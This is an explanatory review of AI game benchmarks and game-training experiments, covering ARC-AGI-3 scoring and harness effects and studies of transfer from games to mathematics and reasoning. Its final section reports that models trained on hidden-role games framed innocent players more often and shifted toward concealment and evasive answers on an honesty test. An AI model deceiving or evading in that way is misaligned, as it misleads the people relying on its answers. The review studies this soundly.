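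Psychologists have known for over a century that people show a similar pattern, in which those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman proposed that a general factor, *g*, explains this. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies the idea to AI, with 39 models from 2019 to 2025 in place of people and 14 benchmarks in place of mental tests. Krakauer points out that in psychology, general intelligence refers to these correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. By that definition, playing many games well shows that a model has breadth, but does not by itself show a general factor.

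Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) looked for such a factor with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which models differ most, then the next such combination, and so on. To decide which components were real, Epoch AI compared their sizes with those from random data. One component was large, a second was borderline, and the others looked like noise. Epoch AI calls the first general capability and the second "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. Models high on Claudiness were good at tasks that require taking actions over many steps but worse at vision and maths.

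The number of factors researchers find depends on which tests they include. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one 2023 study of language models found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another found only one. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most human abilities, and nobody has done the same for AI. If a collection has few games or few visual tasks, researchers could miss a separate factor for them.

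A general factor does not have to be a single mental ability. Models differ in size, in the amount and quality of their training data, and in how much effort developers put into post-training. Improving any of these tends to raise scores on everything. Suppose the overall quality of a model's training has a correlation of 0.85 with both its game score and its coding score, and the two scores have nothing else in common. The scores will then have a correlation of $0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 0.72$ with each other, even if no skill used in the games helps with code.

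Epoch AI warns that correlations also come out higher when a comparison covers a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. GENSTRAT's comparison covered a long period too, and Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, was far behind the leaders from September 2026.

A game score can help predict a coding score even if the two are correlated only because better-trained models do better at both. But another coding test would predict it better, and so might an average of many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. For forecasting, a game benchmark is worth running only if it improves on predictions made from such an average, and of the studies above only GENSTRAT tried to test this.

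The forecast also works only while developers train their models in roughly the usual way. CadiaPlayer and Agent57 played dozens of games but could not write a sentence, so including them would weaken any correlation between games and language tests. The same problem applies to language models, since the game training that raised Game2Player's progress on GameWorld would move it up any ranking based on those games, whether or not it had improved at anything else.

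Models may also score higher on a game while still lacking a particular skill. Epoch AI had models play a complex card game, *Earthborne Rangers*, several times to see whether they learned from experience. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored modestly higher than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 from the year before, but only because they started higher. Epoch AI found no evidence that the newer models were better at learning as they played, which is the ability Chollet wants a test of intelligence to measure.

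## ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games without instructions

Chollet designed ARC-AGI-3 to test how well a system learns as it plays. It consists of 135 small computer games without instructions, so a player has to work out each one by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, released it on March 25, 2026, when the best language models scored below 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Much of the debate about the benchmark is therefore over how much of a score comes from the model rather than the harness.

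### How the games work

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The game waits for every move, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning.

A team of game designers made each game by hand. According to the Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games draw only on knowledge that nearly everyone has, for example that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. The designers ruled out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked the games for similarity. Two games were probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

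The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The designers checked that a million random moves never completed any level after the first.

The games fall into three sets:

| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Demonstration; anyone can play them |
| Semi-private | 55 | Official tests of companies' models |
| Fully private | 55 | The ARC Prize competition |

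The hidden games are harder than the public ones and use different mechanics by design, so scores on different sets are not comparable. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one competition entrant found results on the public games to be a poor guide to results on the hidden ones.

### Scoring against people

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco and paid each at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed all its levels.

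ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sums this up as "Humans score 100%". This means some people solved every game, not that a typical person did. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the benchmark's scale.

This scale, Relative Human Action Efficiency, rewards agents for finishing levels in few moves. The score for level $l$ is:

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

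Here $a_l$ is the number of moves the agent made, and $h_l$ is the median number among the people who completed the level. Time spent thinking does not count. If the median person needed 20 moves and the agent needed 50, the ratio is 0.4 and the score is $0.4^2 = 0.16$, or 16%. The square makes wasted moves expensive, which discourages agents from simply trying everything. The cap of 1.15 limits the reward for beating people. (ARC Prize describes the highest level score as 115%, but the formula squares the cap as well, which gives 132%.)

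Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths. A made-up agent that completes three of the five levels might score as follows:

| Level | Median person's moves | Agent's moves | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1/15 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 16% | 2/15 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3/15 | 5.0% |
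| 4 and 5 | | not completed | 0% | 9/15 | 0% |
| **Game** | | | | | **13.8%** |

An agent that completes only these three levels can score at most 40% on the game, however efficient it is, because they carry 40% of the total weight. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Very low scores are hard to interpret on this scale because very different results can produce the same score. ARC Prize stops an agent once it has made five times as many moves as the median person, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%. An agent that completed only the first level of every five-level game, just within that limit, would score about 0.27% overall. An agent that matched people on the first level of one game in 25 and completed nothing else would get the same score.

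### From below 1% to 100%

ARC Prize's launch announcement gave 0.26% as the score of "frontier AI", without naming a model. The technical report lists four models' scores on the semi-private games: Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and Grok 4.20 at 0.10%. Their average is 0.30%, so the announcement's figure is closer to a typical score than to the best one.

StochasticGoose, a much simpler system from the company Tufa Labs, had done better in a preview competition in the summer of 2025, scoring 12.58% on three hidden games. It used a small network that learned which actions would change the screen. Like the runner-up, it relied on broad search to find solutions by chance.

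The table shows the main scores after launch. They come from ARC Prize's *Results*, its other posts, OpenAI's test in late July, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harnesses also preserve its private reasoning and summarise long histories.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Games | Standard harness | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
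| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | 0.50% | |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Semi-private | 1.5% | |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | 7.8% | |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | 30.2% | |
| July 29 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | 81.2% | 97.7% |
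| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | 70.3% | 100% |

The harness also affects which model comes first. Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points on the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads when both models keep their reasoning.

Some press comparisons ignored these differences. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's score as 99.9%, and many reports compared this with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses and acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase for two months.

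Smaller models remained far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 2.6% in November, although it scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of static puzzles. Evidently, a model that is good at inferring rules from given examples may still be bad at finding them by experiment.

The competition had stricter conditions, since entrants had to publish their solutions and run them offline with limited computing power. Faisal reports that ARC Prize announced the results on December 4, with Tufa Labs winning at 72.56% and the $700,000 grand prize going unclaimed. Tufa's entry had also led at the end of June, when it used an open model with 27 billion weights that played by writing and running Python code. At the time, Tufa found that hand-made tools hurt the model's performance and that it did better when it improvised.

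### What the harnesses changed

At launch, the standard prompt told the model only that it was playing a game and should win, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. The model had no tools. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions that the prompt now invites models to write notes for themselves, so even scores on the standard harness don't all come from the same conditions.

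In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders identify two ways this harness made Sol lose information. After every move, the harness deleted the private reasoning Sol had produced before answering. Sol still had its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold no more than 42 full screens.

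OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, compaction, replaces a long history with a summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the new score with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score is from the harder, hidden games. Sol's standard score was lower on those games, at 7.8%, so the comparison does not show that Sol was better.

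ARC Prize later added a second official harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses these features where a company offers them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
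| High | 54.8% | **99.9%** |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | **62.7%** | 98.6% |

Astra did well at every setting with the adapter. It scored 34 points more with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter's best run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

Surprisingly, Astra did better on the standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. This might be because a model with private reasoning switched off thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. A little private reasoning could then hurt performance by moving useful thoughts out of the reply and into the reasoning that the harness deletes.

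### Writing a program of the game

Some developers went further and had the model turn each game into a computer program. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several such agents. A typical one repeats four steps:

1. It makes moves in the game and records every screen.
2. It writes a program that predicts the next screen after each move.
3. It replays its recorded moves in the program and corrects the code until the predictions match the record.
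4. It searches for a solution inside the program and then tries the solution in the real game.

The agent uses this program to simulate moves, as CadiaPlayer used the written rules it received from the competition's organisers, but the agent has to discover the rules first. As with Lehrach and colleagues' code world models, tests against recorded moves can miss some of the program's mistakes.

Sergey Rodionov's agent, which writes and tests a program of each game, scored 99.0% on the public games in July at a cost of $400. The Schema harness, which also uses this method, reached about 99%, and another agent, Tycho, scored 100%. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) concedes that the first agent's score does not show which part of the method was responsible. Writing a program is not enough by itself, since other agents that did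 so scored 38.1% and 19.8%.

The PRO-LONG harness stores the full history outside the model and lets the model search it with code. According to Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3*, it achieved scores comparable to those of Schema and a similar harness with between a quarter and a sixth as many tokens.

All these figures are for public games, which developers could study while building their agents. To demonstrate the problem, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on these games by replaying human moves. An agent that writes its own program for each game does much more than replay moves, but only a test on hidden games can show how well its design transfers to new ones.

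### Missing ability or poor elicitation?

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's best performance. If elicitation is poor, a low score may reflect the test conditions more than the model's ability.

ARC Prize deliberately chose a minimal harness because it wanted to measure how well a model handles problems that nobody prepared it for. Under Chollet's definition, solutions that people build in don't count as the model's intelligence, and a harness written for these games contains some of its designers' intelligence. Human testers get no special tools or briefing, and ARC Prize thinks a generally intelligent system should not need them either. A shared harness also makes it easier to compare models from different companies.

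The technical report supports this with an experiment. Researchers built harnesses around three of the public games, then tested them on the full public set, which they had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score on a version of the game TR87 rose from 0% to 97.1%. On the game BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness. ARC Prize concludes that success with a specialised harness does not carry over to unfamiliar games.

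BP35 supports that conclusion, but TR87, which was not one of the three games the harness targeted, does not. The harness therefore carried over to at least one new game. Opus 4.6 could play TR87 very well under the right conditions, even though it scored zero without the harness. Across the public games, an agent by the same Duke team scored 50.2% in March, when the official scores were below 1%.

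OpenAI argues that its models learned in training to rely on their earlier reasoning and that customers use them that way, so a test that deletes this reasoning measures performance under conditions that rarely occur in practice. This argument is narrower than a defence of specialised harnesses. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support its claim that the settings matter.

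Chollet accepted much of this. According to The Decoder, he allows general settings "that are available to all API users" but still rules out harnesses made for the benchmark. He noted that this could create a "parity issue" between companies, but considered it tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses.

The adapter seems fairer for comparisons with people, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Scores from the standard harness depend on both the ability to learn a game and the ability to write good notes. Those scores are still useful, since an agent on a long project needs to write good notes too.

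### How earlier models failed

Replays show more directly what the early models lacked. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning records from GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43% on the semi-private games, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18%. Staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it. A person then checked the findings. Three problems came up repeatedly.

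By its sixth move in one game, Opus 4.7 had identified which key rotated a container and which poured paint. It never worked out that it should copy a target pattern by pointing the container the right way and then pouring.

GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as *Breakout*. Across the replays, the models also mistook other games for *Tetris*, *Frogger*, *Pong* and *Sokoban*, though the resemblance was slight. They wasted moves testing rules that did not apply.

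Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 moves under the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing objects, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and made no further progress.

Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a wrong theory of the game and act on it. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, sometimes including the right one, but did not commit to any. In a game of mirrored movements, it identified the mirror effect but then returned to theories based on *Tetris* and *Frogger*.

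A player that forgets its reasoning after each move would probably drift as GPT-5.5 did, so the harness may have caused some of the drifting. Forgetting explains Opus 4.7's behaviour less easily, because Opus stuck to a wrong theory. Confusing a new game with *Breakout* looks like a real weakness in reasoning.

The later scores suggest that the low scores of March 2026 reflected both poor elicitation and missing ability. When Sol kept its reasoning, it scored 38.3% on the easier public games. Under similar conditions, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% on the harder hidden ones. The harness cannot account for that difference, so the newer model must have been much better at these games. Still, the March scores badly understated what models could do at their best. In a test of dangerous capabilities, an underestimate like that would make a model seem safer than it is.

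### How Astra played

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human reference on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This is a demanding comparison because the reference includes only people who completed the level. OpenAI says its models are not told how the test is scored, so Astra was not deliberately saving moves to raise its score.

Leading models now tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games.

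The result measures how much experience Astra needed, not how much computation it used. There was no limit on how long Astra could think between moves. The maximum-effort run cost $17,332, or about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

Astra's notes help explain its efficiency. It described each game in its own shorthand, which recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves should come next. For one puzzle, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms in order. Other models had written similar notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise.

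When ARC Prize let Astra write code in the PRO-LONG harness, Astra built separate tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. The human testers had neither code nor a notepad, so these runs show what the model and its tools can do together.

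The hidden games kept Astra from memorising solutions, but they don't rule out training on similar games. ARC Prize believes that models were trained on puzzles similar to those in the first two ARC benchmarks. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched number codes to colours without being told the code, which suggests that its training data included many ARC puzzles. The format of ARC-AGI-3 has been public since its launch, so a developer could generate thousands of similar games to train on. It is unclear from ARC Prize's results whether any company did. If one did, a high score would be weaker evidence that its model can learn something wholly new.

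### What ARC Prize does not claim

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. When it launched the benchmark, it said that even a perfect score would not prove that a system has it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, takes a similar view. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) praises the symbolic models that Astra builds but says the key question is how robust this ability is. He expects many problems in open-ended tasks outside games.

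ARC Prize itself has reservations about the games. They are deterministic, meaning an action always has the same effect in the same situation, so one careful experiment can show what a key does. They are also closed, meaning each level has a fixed goal and the game shows when the player has reached it. An agent that has learned the rules can work out a complete solution before making another move. A plan for a business or a research project can fail even if it rests on a good understanding of the situation, because other people react and conditions change. Success in such projects is also often impossible to define in advance.

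## GlyphBench and similar experiments: does training on games improve work outside games?

A training experiment can show whether playing games makes a model better at anything else. Researchers compare a model with a copy that has trained on games, as in the Game2Player experiment, but they test both on tasks other than games. A reliable difference must then come from the extra training. Rankings such as GENSTRAT's can't show whether games caused an improvement, because better-trained models tend to do better at everything.

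The improvement might still not come from the games. Practice on almost any automatically marked task can teach a model to finish its answer in time or to put it in the place the marking program checks. A good experiment therefore also trains copies of the model on other material for comparison.

### GlyphBench's three training runs

Creus Castanyer and colleagues started with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model with about 4 billion weights. They trained one copy on 100 games, including puzzles, mazes, dungeon tasks and small arcade games, all displayed as grids of symbols. Training took 100 updates. For each one, the model made 1,024 attempts, in groups of 32 at the same game.

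The training method compares each attempt with the others in its group. The advantage of attempt $i$ is its score minus the group's average:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} R_j$$

Suppose three attempts in a group score 0.8, 0.2 and −0.4. The average is 0.2, so the advantages are 0.6, 0 and −0.6. Training makes everything the model wrote in the first attempt, including its reasoning, more likely, and everything in the third less likely. If all three had scored 0.8, the advantages would all be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. The method is crude because a bad move in a winning attempt gets the same credit as a good one.

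On new instances of the 100 games, the model's average score rose from 0.012 to 0.319, on a scale from −1 to 1. Two other copies of the model were trained with the same method and batch size, one on 100 difficult maths problems and the other on 100 programming problems.

All the models then took the same test, Reasoning Gym, which generates problems in algebra, geometry, logic and other areas. The test had 3,100 problems from 31 tasks, with three attempts at each problem and up to about 32,000 tokens per answer:

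| Extra training | Correct answers | Game-trained model's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | **63.48%** | | |
| Mathematics | 62.29% | 1.19 | 0.38 to 2.02 |
| Code | 58.98% | 4.51 | 3.62 to 5.40 |
| None | 56.04% | 7.44 | 6.55 to 8.34 |

Creus Castanyer and colleagues calculated the intervals by drawing 10,000 random samples from the test problems, allowing repeats, and working out the lead in each sample. Each interval covers the middle 95% of these leads. None of the three intervals includes zero, so the leads are unlikely to be due to a lucky choice of problems.

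The intervals don't account for chance variation between training runs. Each copy comes from a single run, and a second run with different random choices could easily score a point higher or lower. A difference of that size matters little for the 7.44-point gain over the original model but a lot for the 1.19-point lead over training on mathematics.

Game training's lead over maths training also depends on the test conditions. The maths-trained model came first when answers were limited to about 2,000 or 8,000 tokens, and there was no clear difference at 16,000. The maths-trained model also solved slightly more problems at least once in three attempts, 74.74% against 74.19%, though this gap could be due to chance.

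The training sets also differed in variety, because the games could supply new situations throughout training while the other two copies kept practising the same 100 problems. The experiment is good evidence that training on games can improve reasoning on other tasks, but weak evidence that games can be better for this than mathematics, as the paper suggests.

### Competition mathematics and software

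Creus Castanyer and colleagues also compared the game-trained model with the original on harder outside tests. MathArena uses problems from mathematics competitions, and the two SWE-bench tests ask a model to fix problems in real software projects:

| Test | Original model | Game-trained model | Change, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathArena | 78.55% | 78.42% | −0.14 | −2.46 to 2.19 |
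| SWE-bench Verified | 9.60% | 7.20% | −2.40 | −4.80 to 0.00 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 7.99% | 8.85% | 0.87 | −1.56 to 3.30 |

The training made almost no difference overall in competition mathematics. The number of solved tasks fell from 48 to 36 out of 500 on SWE-bench Verified and rose from 46 to 51 out of 576 on SWE-bench Pro. Neither change is conclusive. A standard test compares the tasks solved only before training with those solved only after it. By that test, if training had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 8% of the time on Verified and 58% of the time on Pro.

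This comparison did not include the maths- and code-trained copies. If training on 100 programming problems would also have left the SWE-bench scores unchanged, the lack of a gain would reflect the small amount of training rather than a weakness of training on games.

### Arcade games, box puzzles and self-play

Other experiments also found gains outside games, and their controls help to explain the gains. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a method they call ViGaL to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, on two simple games. In *Snake*, the model picked the best and worst next moves for a given position. In *Rotation*, it judged whether an object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees.

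After training on both games, the model's score rose from 68.0% to 71.9% on MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, and from 54.3% to 58.0% on MMMU, which covers college subjects. With *Snake* alone, they compared several ways of training. The scores below are averages over mathematics, geometry, and arithmetic about scenes of 3D blocks:

| Training on *Snake* | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
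| RL, with random moves marked as correct | 49.4% |
| Imitating correct answers | 47.2% |
| RL, without hints on how to reason | 59.5% |
| RL, with hints | **62.3%** |

The random-move control shows that practice in the answer format was not enough, so the model had to learn something about which moves were good.

The average combines very different gains across subjects, however. The fully trained *Snake* model gained 27.7 points on the block scenes and 10.2 in geometry, but only 1.7 in mathematics. Its hints also contained some mathematics, such as advice to calculate distances on the grid to find the nearest apple.

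Xie and colleagues report that the model trained on both games beat MM-Eureka, a maths-trained model, by 28.7 points in geometry. But MM-Eureka scored 3.8% on one of the two geometry tests, where the original Qwen model scored 45.6%. A drop that large looks more like a problem with the answer format than a loss of geometrical skill, so the 28.7-point lead is weak evidence that training on games improves geometry.

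Transfer to other games was also uneven. Without further training, the ViGaL model scored 1,370 in *Ms. Pac-Man*, compared with 670 for the original model, but it scored 0 in *Breakout*, where the original scored 9, and both scored −26 in *Pong*.

*lmgame-Bench* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL on *Sokoban* and *Tetris*. The model's results improved in other games, in Blocksworld (a planning problem about stacking blocks) and in WebShop, the simulated shopping site. The WebShop gain is more interesting than the Blocksworld one because Blocksworld, like *Sokoban*, is about moving objects in the right order, while shopping has little in common with either. However, a comparison with the untrained model alone can't show whether the games were responsible or whether any practice at acting over several steps would have helped. Game training can also lower WebShop scores, as practice on BabyAI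 did.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and three-card Kuhn poker. The model played both sides of each game, so its opponent improved as it did. One side often has an advantage, such as moving first, so the method compares each result with the running average for that game and side. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and its scores fell.

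The researchers tested five models on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning:

| Average over eight benchmarks | Original | Imitating expert games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | **44.5%** |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | **49.6%** |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | **33.8%** |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | **25.9%** |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | **61.8%** |

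The first three are base models, which have had little or no training in following instructions. They gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the other two gained 2.0 and 1.4. Much of what the base models learned was probably what ordinary post-training teaches. The game results also suggest this. Self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average win rate over six games from 18.7% to 59.5%, but Qwen's ordinary instruction-trained version already reached 57.6%.

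The opponent also mattered. Against a fixed opponent, the model found weaknesses to exploit and its reasoning scores improved less, and against an opponent that moved at random, its performance collapsed. *Stratagem* (2026) argues that the result of a game is a poor guide to which reasoning will be useful elsewhere. Its method gives more credit to abstract reasoning that could apply outside the game, and it reports transfer to mathematics, general reasoning and code generation.

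### From logic puzzles to mathematics

Logic puzzles are closer to mathematics than arcade games are, so transfer should be easier. Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *LogicPuzzleRL*, trained a model on seven types, including Sudoku and puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Its average over seven mathematics tests rose from 44.51% to 48.17%, but the gain was far from general:

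| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gaokao 2024 | 32.97% | 47.25% |
| AMC 2023 | 47.50% | 55.00% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.33% | 20.00% |
| MATH | 66.34% | 67.26% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.59% | 31.85% |
| GSM8K | 92.34% | 91.58% |
| Minerva | 26.47% | 24.26% |

The whole gain came from the first three tests, while the average over the other four fell by 0.7 points. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the 6.67-point rise in its score means two more correct answers. Training only on Zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house, lowered the overall average to 43.95%. Wong and colleagues found that the benefit was mostly on problems of medium difficulty, and that scores on the easiest and hardest problems changed little or fell slightly.

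Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, object that such studies used fairly easy tests and mostly counted single attempts. They also object that *Enigmata*, another puzzle study, included mathematics in its training. Their own experiment used four kinds of grid puzzle and no mathematics. Their model, a 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 3, first imitated correct puzzle solutions written by a stronger DeepSeek model, then practised puzzles by RL. The test was the hard section of OlymMATH, with 100 olympiad-level problems:

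| Training so far | OlymMATH, one attempt | OlymMATH, any of 32 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 16% | 9.4% |
| Imitation | 2.7% | 23% | 27.0% |
| Imitation, then ordinary RL | 2.8% | 29% | **29.6%** |
| Imitation, then RL with a bonus for unusual solutions | **3.2%** | **36%** | 28.5% |

The third column counts a problem as solved if at least one of 32 attempts is right. If a model has a chance $p$ of solving a problem each time, its chance of at least one success is

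$$1 - (1 - p)^{32}$$

With $p = 1.4\%$, this is about 36%, so very small improvements in $p$ can produce large gains in this measure. These gains are useful if someone can pick out the right answer among the 32, as with a proof that a computer can check, but a person who asks only once would hardly notice them.

The rise from 16 to 36 solved problems is substantial, but how much of it came from the bonus is less certain. The version with the bonus solved 16 problems that the ordinary version missed and missed nine that the ordinary version solved, a split that chance could easily produce. On the AIME, nearly all the gain came from imitation. The imitated solutions contained no mathematics, but the DeepSeek model that wrote them had trained on mathematics, so the OLMo model may have picked up a style of reasoning that did not originate in puzzles.

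### What the models may have learned

Game training may raise scores by teaching models to finish their answers within the token limit. In GlyphBench's main test, the original model hit the limit in 22.55% of its answers and the game-trained model in 6.54%. If about 46% of the additional finished answers were right, they would account for the entire 7.44-point gain. The gain also shrank as the limit rose, from 9.2 points at 8,000 tokens to 8.4 at 16,000 and 7.4 at 32,000. It disappeared on MathArena, where models could write up to 65,500 tokens, but those problems were also of a different kind.

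Maths and code training also reduced unfinished answers, so that reduction can't by itself explain why game training did better. Game training cut the average answer in GlyphBench from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700 but lengthened ViGaL's answers, so there is no simple rule that shorter or longer answers are better.

The tests may also resemble the games. Eight of Reasoning Gym's 31 tasks are games. On the other 23, the GlyphBench model still improved from 48.52% to 58.12% with the 8,000-token limit, so the gain was not confined to tasks labelled as games. But the gain was largest in problems about networks (16.1 percentage points) and puzzles like Chollet's ARC (15.6). Finding a route through a maze is good practice for the network problems, and reading a grid of symbols is good practice for the ARC-like puzzles. In algebra, which resembles the games less, the gain was 12.3 points.

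ViGaL shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Training on *Snake*, which is played on a grid, helped most with questions about coordinates and algebraic expressions, while training on *Rotation* helped most with questions about angles and lengths. These results suggest that some of the transfer comes from fairly specific skills that the game and the test share.

The most ambitious explanation is that games teach general habits of reasoning. In Kuhn poker, a player who has the lowest card and faces a bet can compare folding, which loses one chip, with calling, which loses two. Working through cases like this is useful in mathematics too. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for such habits in the trained model's work. Case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of games and 71% of maths solutions, while expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of games and 28% of maths solutions. High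 rates in both are consistent with transfer, but they don't prove that the habit came from the games or caused the higher scores.

Maniparambil and colleagues tracked their model's reasoning habits through each stage of training. After imitating puzzle solutions, the model checked its work about four times per maths answer, compared with 0.1 times before, and began to try guesses and abandon them. Ordinary RL then made it calculate and check for longer, but cut guessing by 70% and backtracking by 80%. The bonus for unusual solutions partly restored guessing and fully restored backtracking. On the 16 problems that only the model trained with the bonus solved, three of the 24 successful attempts contained the sequences of guessing and backtracking that the researchers were looking for. The habits clearly spread from puzzles to mathematics, but these sequences can explain only a few of the new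 solutions.

Experiments with maths training suggest why transfer can go either way. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same maths problems, and on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. After training, the Qwen model used an average of 2.7 strategies per question, down from 3.2. The researchers propose that RL mostly changes how often a model chooses strategies it already has. A model would then improve on tasks that need the strategies training favoured and get worse on tasks that need those it suppressed. This would also explain why training on Zebra puzzles hurt when training on other puzzles helped, and why a result for one Qwen model may not hold for other models.

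Training on subjects other than games can also transfer. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base by RL on mathematics alone. Its score rose from 29.7% to 40.6% on a programming test and from 10.0% to 28.2% on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. Mathematics seems unlikely to help with CoQA, so the model probably improved there because it had learned to give answers in a usable form.

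Most of the gains in these experiments could come from finishing answers, giving them in a usable form and practising closely related skills. General reasoning habits probably also contribute, but no study has yet separated their effect from that of the other factors.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on games and then measured its ability to hack, help with weapons or automate AI research. The closest experiment looked at deception. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training Qwen3 models with RL on three hidden-role games, in which some players secretly work against the rest. After training, the models more often framed players they knew to be innocent. On AI-LieDar, a test of honesty outside these games, they shifted from outright lies towards concealment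 and evasive answers.

The shift suggests that game training can change how a model deceives in other settings, but it does not show that the models became better at deceiving. In the games, the secret side won 37.5% of the time against an unfamiliar opponent, Qwen3.8-27B, both before and after RL, so what it had learned against its practice opponents did not carry over.

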